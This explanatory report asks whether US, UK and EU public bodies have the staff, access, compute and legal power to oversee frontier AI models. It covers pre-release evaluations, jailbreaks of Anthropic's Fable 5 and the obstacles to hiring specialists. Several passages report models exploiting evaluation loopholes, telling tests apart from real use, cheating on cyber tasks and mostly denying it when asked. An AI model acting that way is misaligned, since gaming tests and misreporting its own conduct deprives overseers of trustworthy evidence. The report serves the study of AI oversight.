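# Whether regulators can build enough technical capacity to oversee frontier AI systems

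## What must a regulator of frontier AI be able to do?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up a public body to test the models or enforce rules on their developers. Most of the people, computers and records needed to judge a model are inside the companies. A public body has technical capacity if it can still reach and defend its own judgement about a model.

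### Frontier models and how developers test them

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the term "frontier AI" its regulatory meaning. They applied it to foundation models (models trained on very broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) so capable that they could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows which are dangerous. They also conceded that the definition was too loose for a statute. Legislators have tended to use the number of arithmetic operations in training instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining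 Frontier*).

Before release, the developer's staff evaluate the model, and they often invite outsiders to do so too. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give the model a practice computer network to break into. They might also pose as criminals and try to talk it past its refusals. This is called red-teaming, and a trick that works is called a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its release in June 2026.

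Tests of this kind can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out, since a tester who gets no dangerous answer may have prompted the model poorly or run out of time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

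The developer faces the same difficulty from a much better position. Its staff chose the training data, watched the model change during training, and know which internal tests went badly. The regulator knows less about the product than the company does, which is called information asymmetry. Outsiders can often only query the model and read its replies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this depends on the developer's discretion.

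Some of the asymmetry comes from secrecy, which a disclosure rule can fix. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the rest is harder to fix, because the gap between what the systems can do and what their overseers can understand is also widening, and full disclosure is little use to overseers who cannot understand it. The relative size of the two problems matters, because if secrecy were the whole problem, a legislature could pass a reporting law and hire a few clerks to receive the reports.

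### The parts of technical capacity

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) divides the capacity of an AI governance institution into infrastructure and people. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) uses a longer list, which it credits to Reuel and colleagues (2025): assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring. Most of these are tasks, and a list of inputs is more useful for working out what a government must acquire. There are five inputs: skilled staff, access, computing power, legal authority and independence. An agency can fail if it lacks any one of them.

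A regulator needs staff who know which experiments to run. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past the safeguards of Fable 5, which was only days old. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. How alarming this is depends on whether weaker models already on sale can do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, so a regulator needs to be able to run the comparison itself. An agency that has the model, the computers and the power to ban, but no staff who would think to make this comparison, can only react to the initial finding.

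People disagree about how much technical skill a regulator needs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows a distinction from the sociologists Collins and Evans between interactional expertise, which lets an official hold a credible conversation with developers, and contributory expertise, which comes from building the systems oneself. AI governance now relies on interactional expertise, and the paper argues that this starts to fall short as models become more capable and harder to inspect.

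*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading outputs), grey-box access (some view of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (all of the internals, plus the ability to train the model further). It treats time and information about the model as separate dimensions of access. If an agency's biologists ask a model for help with a pathogen and it refuses every time, they learn only that the safeguards work against their own questions. To learn what a cleverer attacker would get, they need a version without the refusals, which only the developer can supply, however skilled the agency's staff or powerful its computers. Even good access helps little if it is brief. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude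 Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

A regulator needs substantial computing power, partly because rare dangerous behavior is easy to miss in a small number of tests. If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of a hundred, an agency that runs 20 attempts has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no success. With 300 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. A 1% success rate is worrying in a product with hundreds of millions of users, yet the agency that runs only 20 attempts will most likely report that it found nothing, even if it has excellent staff and full access. Each attempt is expensive when the model works for hours on a task. Anthropic has offered government testers a significant allocation of its own computing power, which would ease the shortage, but the company would then be supplying the resources for its own test.

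Without legal authority, a regulator sees only what a company chooses to show. This problem is greatest for models that a company uses internally but has not released. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator needs to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish jurisdiction, but cannot compel the company to disclose them until it has jurisdiction. Even skilled, well-equipped testers cannot solve this problem without a statute such as New York's, which addresses it in part by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. California's SB 53 has no such requirement.

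A regulator must be independent if others are to believe its findings. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, after hearing of Amazon's findings, forbade Anthropic to provide Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points out that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a quarrel over how it could use the models, and that the complaint came from another company, Amazon, whose chief executive took it to a cabinet secretary. The technical case may have been sound, but outsiders could not tell whether the order was based on that case or on a grudge. They would have had the same reason to doubt officials friendly to Anthropic who declared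 the models safe.

### Testers, regulators and standard-setters

People discussing AI oversight often confuse three kinds of public body. A tester evaluates models, reports what it finds and can give advice, but it needs the company's agreement to get access. UK AISI is a tester, and so is CAISSI in the US Commerce Department (formerly CAISI, from June 2025 to autumn 2026, and before that the US AI Safety Institute). A regulator can compel a company to hand over material and can punish it if it refuses or breaks the rules. The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is a regulator. A standard-setter defines what counts as a proper test or an acceptable result, for others to apply.

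Government evaluators had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the June order came from an authority that was not connected to them. That authority acted under export-control law, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Software engineers have a common scale for the severity of a vulnerability, but Anthropic notes that no agreed scale exists for jailbreaks, so governments have no agreed point at which to act.

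Public accounts still conflict over whether a workaround exposed the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found one that did. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. It also says CAISSI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong, though this is Anthropic's account of CAISSI's view. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June. Rasser concludes that creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings are separate problems, and that Congress has to solve both.

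In practice, a government body that tests models can gain a regulator's leverage without a regulator's duties. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary in name only. Since June, a company that declines has had to consider what the government did ten days after the order. The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October,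 Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

### Thirty days before a release

In a simpler, hypothetical arrangement, a statute requires developers to give 30 days' notice of a frontier release and lets an agency impose conditions on the release or delay it. If a company gives that notice on a Monday, the agency has about 21 working days to act.

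In the first two, the agency decides whether the law covers the model. It reads the company's statement of training compute and has a lawyer work on the question with an engineer who can audit the figure. The engineer is needed because the figure may be misleading. Caputo argues that developers increasingly get new capability from methods other than a bigger initial training run, such as letting a model reason longer when it answers, and that a threshold on training operations may miss those gains.

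For the rest of the first week, the agency reviews the developer's own evaluation results, its description of the training data, its plan for safeguards and any record of trouble during internal use. A machine-learning researcher who has trained large models does this best, since the task is to notice what is missing, such as a cyber test that the company ran only on an earlier version, or the transcripts behind a summary score. The agency then demands the transcripts, a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues would reserve their deepest access level for models with step-changes in capability and for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation, as it does here. A security officer has to arrange for the material to arrive safely, because a leak from the agency would itself do serious harm.

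Testing runs from about day six to day fifteen. Evaluation engineers repeat a sample of the company's tests, and a statistician works out how many attempts each result needs. Biologists, chemists and security researchers, some with clearances, run tests that the company has not seen. Red-teamers attack the safeguards. Specialists in model internals look for signs that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Someone also runs the same tasks on models already on the market, for the reason the Amazon case illustrates.

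Then the agency shows the company its draft findings, and the company disputes them. If the red-teamers have found a jailbreak and the company replies that it is trivial, the agency's experts have to judge how serious it is. Anthropic has proposed four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic is one of the companies the agency would oversee.

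In the last few days, a senior official decides with the help of a lawyer and someone who can explain the technical reasons in plain writing. Rasser proposes remedies of increasing severity, from a patch with monitoring, to narrower access and extra logging, to temporary restrictions and, for an acute threat, an emergency order. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the government, and orders lapse if the government misses its deadlines.

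It is doubtful that 30 days is enough. Charnock and colleagues put the longest assessments now available at more than 20 working days, which would fill the whole window and leave no time to read or debate the results. Rasser replies that the review would run largely alongside the red-teaming that companies already do. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes starting much earlier, as in US aircraft certification. The regulator would authorise the training run, agree a list of requirements and a plan of experiments with the company during training, and check the results against the list afterwards. The agency's staff would have months to learn about the model, but they would need to know in advance which requirements guarantee safety and which experiments would show that each one is met. *Certified Safe* lists both among the main unsolved challenges.

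### How much capacity is enough

A regulator has enough technical capacity if it can check a company's claims about a model before release, find what the company did not disclose, defend its decisions in court, and do all of this again for the next model.

The first ability is the easiest to observe. If the agency's own staff can't reproduce the important results in the time they have, they are only repeating the company's numbers. Evidence of the second would be findings that were not in the developer's file, such as a capability its tests missed or an internal system it had not mentioned. A regulator needs to be able to make such findings because developers can miss dangers in good faith, and reporting an inadequate test honestly doesn't make it adequate. For the same reason, it isn't enough to enforce honest disclosure and leave the rest to liability law, as someone who thinks this asks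 too much of a regulator might propose.

To survive in court, a regulator's decision needs a legal power that covers the case and a written record that connects the evidence to the remedy. The June order was vulnerable on both points. Rasser recounts that within two weeks Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had sued on the ground that no statute the government might cite authorized the order, and that the government had published no technical finding it could use in its defense.

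Fourth, a regulator must be able to maintain the other three abilities over time. Tests become outdated as models improve, specialists leave, and a legal trigger can stop covering the technology it was meant to catch. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to keep the Act's compute threshold in line with advancing technology, so the Commission needs people who can tell when the threshold no longer works.

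## How much capacity do the existing AI bodies have?

CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office each have a different part of what a regulator needs. The UK institute has the most money and a long public record of testing, but it cannot compel companies to act. The EU office can fine a developer and restrict a model's sale, but it is still hiring the people who would have to justify such a decision. CAISI is part of the US government, which has direct authority over most frontier developers, but it has a small budget and no legal power of its own.

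### Money and staff

Press accounts put CAISI's budget at either $10 million or $15 million a year, depending on whether they count a federal loan. Congress appropriates $10 million. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government technology projects, is spread over two years and adds $5 million this year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves the loan out and puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

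UK AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. It is 5.9 times the $15 million figure for CAISI and 8.9 times the $10 million figure. A somewhat weaker pound would bring the second ratio down to eight, so the two accounts don't really disagree. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what CAISI can plan on, because anyone hired with the loan will still need a salary when it runs out.

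Neither ratio includes the additional £120 million that the Chancellor announced for UK AISI in October, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no spending period. If UK AISI spent the money in one year, its budget would nearly triple. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year, a rise of about 45%.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer reports that its total staff is over three times the size of CAISI's. That is about what their budgets would suggest. If an American employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. UK AISI also has priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, although it shares them with other users.

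The two EU AI Office units closest to frontier models together employ 71 people, and the European Commission expects about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The European figure covers everyone in the two units, while the British one leaves out policy and operations staff. One of the European units handles regulation and compliance, so many of the 71 are probably lawyers and policy officers.

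| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | £66 million, before the extra £120 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Under a third of UK AISI's total | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | 71 in two units, about 40 more posts expected in 2027 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it under the AI Act |
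| Power to act on a finding | None | None | Fines, required changes, withdrawal from the market |
| Testing record | Tests continue, but publication stopped in June 2026 | More than 30 systems by the end of 2025 | Could not compel a test until August 2026 |

### CAISSI's six teams

CAISSI, now short for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is a research unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams. Frontier Assessment, whose work is closest to a regulator's, evaluates models with their developers before release, studies foreign systems and briefs officials. The Cyber team measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, and the Chem/Bio team measures their abilities in chemistry and biology, including designing molecules.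 Agent Security attacks AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) to see whether an outsider can hijack them. Applied Systems studies AI in ordinary work, including how much it raises productivity. The Partnerships team manages the agreements with developers and helps write voluntary standards.

On paper, these teams cover most of the specialisms that a 30-day review of a new model would need, but they have few resources for the amount of work they are given. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISSI seventeen tasks, including research on global competition and coordinating other agencies, so this year's $15 million averages less than $900,000 a task. At the end of September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring.

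Transformer reports that CAISI's staff are widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. A small team of this quality can do a lot if developers give it models and someone acts on its findings, but neither is certain. Developers submit models under voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. No official or company has a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds.

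The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how little influence CAISI's findings can have. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and the evaluations had little effect on it.

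It is hard to know what CAISSI's tests have found, partly because the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments that same month. The best public evidence is in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISSI. The comparison is suggestive, but CAISSI may still have found some, since developers write the cards and its findings may go instead to the national security agencies it works with. Anthropic has also described CAISSI researchers testing the old and new safeguards of Fable 5.

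CAISI can probably check a developer's claims in the fields where it has a team, but no public evidence shows that it has found a serious problem that a developer had missed or left out. It makes no binding decisions, so it has none to defend in court. Its main weakness is that its capacity may not last. Its funding is partly borrowed, it has no permanent head, and a new administration could redirect it because Congress has not written its responsibilities into law. A House bill would write them into law and raise its budget to $20 million.

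### What UK AISI has found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough for outsiders to judge its work. It began evaluating models in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results from more than 30 systems, the latest from October 2025. Unless noted otherwise, the testers ran each task ten times on each model and tracked the best score any model had reached by a given date.

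The testers graded cyber security tasks by the experience a human would need. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By the end of 2025 they completed 50% of them on average, and one model had become the first to finish tasks that usually take a human more than ten years to learn. The length of task that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.

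In biology, the institute tested people as well as models. It asked non-experts to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory plan, for recovering a virus. Some could use frontier models, and the others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have. In related work, the institute had laboratory staff try out some protocols written by models to check whether plans that its graders scored highly would work.

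Regulators need experiments like this one more than they need another model benchmark, because the experiments show whether a product helps a novice more than a search engine would. But they are slow and expensive, and developers have reasons both to publish the results and to withhold them.

The work on safeguards bears most directly on whether a public body can find what a company has missed. The institute's experts needed 40 times more effort to jailbreak one model than another released six months earlier, but they found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse exposed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on almost any forbidden request. Beaumont directs the institute and was writing to celebrate its year, but the developers'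 own system cards credit the institute with similar findings.

Some newer results cast doubt on testing itself. When the institute checked five leading models in July 2026, it found that every one of them had cheated on its cyber tasks. Most of the models did not admit this when asked, according to Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A score may therefore overstate what a model can do by legitimate means, and nobody will know unless a person or a reliable tool reads the record of each attempt. That takes staff time, and a body the size of CAISSI has little of it.

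Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays where it is now, an agency that delays a closed model because of its cyber capabilities gains perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with similar capabilities.

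The trend report has limits as an oversight tool. The institute pooled its results and did not set out to compare particular models or developers, so the report does not show whether any one product is safe. Ten attempts per task are enough to estimate an average but too few to catch rare behavior. The institute also says it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

Results of this kind go out of date quickly. The report measured progress in software with hour-long tasks, which models completed less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. By August 2026, an AI Security Institute job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, described models that could work independently for days. An agency that had built its tests around hour-long tasks would have had to replace them within about a year.

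Ministers listen to the institute. In July 2026 the government announced that responsibility for it would pass from the science department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, as the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets out. The same office houses the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, whose job is to direct AI strategy and speed up the use of AI in public services. The move puts the institute's testers close to decision-makers, but also to colleagues whose success depends on AI adoption.

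So far the closeness has not kept the institute from giving unwelcome advice. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute's staff, who believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the staff wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". A larger staff would not solve this problem, because more testing cannot provide a reliable way to make a model safe.

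The institute is also moving into standard-setting. It will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's expertise, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute still has no regulatory powers. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give it binding functions. The minister's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), made no such commitment and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The institute therefore depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that it had both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By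 September there were reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not submit their newest models (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). On 12 October the government announced that evaluations of the latest generation were under way, after work with the developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

UK AISI has shown more clearly than the other two bodies that government employees can check a frontier developer's claims and find faults the developer's own staff missed. Its funding and library of tests should let it keep doing this for some years. But it has no guarantee of access to the next model, and it cannot require a developer to fix the faults it finds.

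### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, seven months before the AI Act came into force. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models across all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it can run a demanding evaluation.

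The main reason to doubt that the EU AI Office has enough capacity is its staff numbers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites an estimate by the think tank Pour Demain that the office will need at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills all of the posts it expects in 2027, the two units will have about 111 people and would need about 50 more by 2030. The real gap is probably larger, because not everyone in the compliance unit can be working on general-purpose models. Pour Demain wants stronger supervision, but nobody has made a strong public case that 71 staff are enough.

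The office also has many other duties. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) lists several, including coordinating work on technical standards, leading the drafting of codes of practice, commissioning safety research and representing the Commission in the G7 and other forums. Recent amendments to the Act also made the office responsible for supervising AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities are meant to handle most other AI systems, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points. Where those authorities are missing or inexperienced, questions are likely to go to the office instead.

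The Commission has several ways to supplement its small staff. It has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, nearly as many people as work in the two units. The experts can warn the office of a systemic risk, and the office can appoint them to evaluate a model. They are outside advisers, however, and Christoph points out that few independent evaluators anywhere have the skills to assess a frontier model. Many of those who do will have worked for developers or want to.

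The Commission also pays closer attention to companies that have not signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, of which Meta is the most prominent. These companies can expect more questions, while signatories can expect more trust and fewer requests for information. This is a sensible way to use 71 people if signing the code is a good sign of careful conduct, but if a signatory's tests are inadequate, the office would be looking hardest at the wrong company.

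A developer can also settle a case by offering binding commitments, much as companies do in EU competition cases. A settlement saves the office a long investigation, but its staff must understand the model nearly as well as they would to impose a fine, because they have to judge whether the commitments would reduce the risk.

Christoph compares the office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, though none of the early cases ended in a fine during the first year. These cases show that the Commission is willing to confront large American companies, but they are less reassuring about the office's capacity. The platform team had a larger staff and could draw on years of experience with competition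 law, whereas no comparable experience exists for testing frontier models.

Of the three bodies, the AI Office is in the best position to defend a decision in court, because its powers and penalties are set by statute. It has yet to show that it can defend the technical evidence for a decision. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for a company of Alphabet's size would exceed €9 billion, and a company facing that fine would pay experts to challenge every measurement behind it. To answer them, the office would need staff who had run the tests themselves or understood them well enough to respond.

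In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the factory inspectorate of 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan (2026) uses this history to argue for expert institutions such as UK AISI. The comparison fits the EU AI Office better because, like the inspectorate, it has a law to enforce, while UK AISI does not. The history also gives some reason for patience, since a regulator can start far too small and still become useful if its government keeps hiring.

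### California and New York

California and New York have given administrative work under their frontier AI laws to agencies that already existed for other purposes. Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's RAISE Act places its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

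The Californian office knows how to pass an urgent warning to the police, hospitals and utilities, and the New York department has long experience of examining companies that are reluctant to share information. But both laws rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. An official could see that a summary of a biological risk assessment was missing a section, but would need biologists, machine-learning engineers and access to the model to judge whether the assessment was any good. The nearest public body with all of these is CAISSI, which has no duty to help a state and no team that is hiring.

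## Why is it hard for governments to hire and keep AI specialists?

An AI researcher who moves from a frontier developer to a government body usually gives up more than half of their income and waits months for a start date. In the United States, they may also have to part with shares in the company they are leaving. Low pay gets most of the blame for governments' trouble in recruiting, but other obstacles must matter too, because UK AISI has recruited far more successfully than CAISI under almost the same pay ceiling as most of the US government.

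### Pay

In 2025 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most American civil servants, stopped at $195,200. A separate scale for a small number of senior officials reached $250,600, which was also the limit on total yearly pay, including bonuses, for anyone on the General Schedule. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, compares these ceilings with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the federal cap and senior researchers five times the cap or more. On the 2025 General Schedule, those multiples come to about $390,000 and nearly $1 million.

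European bodies pay no better. Most UK AISI staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Recent job postings at the EU AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025, although EU officials pay very little tax.

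American agencies can pay an annual bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). But because total pay is capped, someone earning $195,200 can gain at most $55,400, so the larger percentages are worth least to the most senior specialists. OPM can also grant "critical position pay" above the cap for particular posts. An agency with that permission is still limited by its budget. A hundred engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, five times what Congress appropriates for CAISI.

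### Delay, citizenship and clearance

Even the faster federal hiring routes usually take three to six months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI. This is partly because hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialists, so an agency needs a few experts before it can recruit the rest efficiently.

The European Commission is also slow to hire. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that applicants to the AI Office have taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser, who was to evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. The post was still vacant the following autumn, after the rules on those models had taken effect.

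Nationality rules further shrink the pool of candidates. CAISI employs only US citizens, yet non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. The AI Office can employ only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of these people prefer the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels. UK AISI, by contrast, can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, leads its red team.

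Security clearances delay hiring further. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take six months to more than a year. Only citizens can obtain one, and the standards on past drug use may put off candidates from Silicon Valley. Much model testing needs no clearance, but evaluators need one to judge whether a model has revealed a genuine weapons secret, which only a government can judge with confidence.

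### What a company researcher gives up

To see how the conflict-of-interest rules work, suppose a researcher at a frontier developer earns a salary of $300,000 and holds $1 million in restricted stock units, which are shares the company has promised but not yet handed over. A quarter of them vest, or become the researcher's property, in each of the next four years. The researcher also owns $400,000 of shares that have already vested. CAISI offers the researcher a two-year post testing frontier models at the General Schedule maximum of $195,200.

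A researcher who resigns to take the post normally loses the unvested units (Nextgov/FCW, *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). Two years of lower salary cost another $209,600. If the share price doesn't change, the total loss is about $1.2 million before tax. A researcher who later returned to the company would probably receive new stock, which would offset some of the loss.

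The $400,000 of vested shares creates a different problem, a conflict of interest. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars officials from taking a personal and substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. They can comply by selling the shares or by staying out of such matters. Staying out is easy when the shares have nothing to do with the job. Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's technology chief, kept stock units in the clothing-rental company Rent the Runway and promised, in an ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics, to avoid matters affecting it unless he obtained a waiver. But our researcher's shares are in a company whose models CAISSI is meant to test. In practice they would have to sell, because otherwise they could not work on that company's models, and perhaps not on its rivals' either, since a finding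 that delays a competitor may raise the value of their own shares.

Selling also means giving up future growth, which may be the largest cost of all. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. At that value, shares sold for $100,000 in early 2023 could have been worth up to $22.5 million, before dilution from later share issues. Giving up such sums deters people from joining government. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Ethics rules pose obstacles to Trump’s Silicon Valley backers joining government* that the requirement to sell conflicting investments or put them in a blind trust got in the way of talks between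 the incoming administration and several prominent technology figures.

Taking leave would cost our researcher much less than resigning. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. § 209, generally forbids federal employees to accept outside pay for their government work. The Justice Department opinion *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) concludes that the vesting of stock units during a government post does not, on its face, break this law if the units were earned earlier. The opinion concerns employees of technology companies who take one or two years of unpaid leave to join the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. On those terms, our researcher would keep all the stock and lose only the $209,600 in salary.

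They would still own the stock while testing models, though, and § 208 would still apply. The Office of Government Ethics advises that a conflict can arise as soon as someone receives stock units, even before any vest. The opinion therefore helps an engineer modernising a tax agency's software far more than it helps someone evaluating frontier models. The Office of Legal Counsel described the programme as a way to find technologists for federal modernisation.

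Special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days in a year, may keep drawing their company salary even on days when the government pays them. But 130 days is only about half a working year, and they are not exempt from § 208.

The restrictions on later work are lighter than people often suppose. Former officials are permanently barred from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part, such as the review of a particular company's model. Our researcher could go back to the developer but could not argue its side in a dispute over a test they had run for CAISSI. This matters little to someone who wants to return to research, but more to someone who hopes to manage a company's relations with its regulator.

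### Special hiring routes

Congress and OPM have created several ways round the ordinary hiring process. Each removes some of the obstacles and leaves others in place.

| Route | Who can come | What it eases | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Applicants for jobs where candidates are scarce, including technical AI jobs until 2028 | The agency skips the formal ranking of candidates | Ordinary pay and conflict rules |
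| Excepted service (Schedule A) | Most people, depending on the category | No examination, and OPM can add categories without Congress | Ordinary pay; the category for critical needs allows at most 60 days a year |
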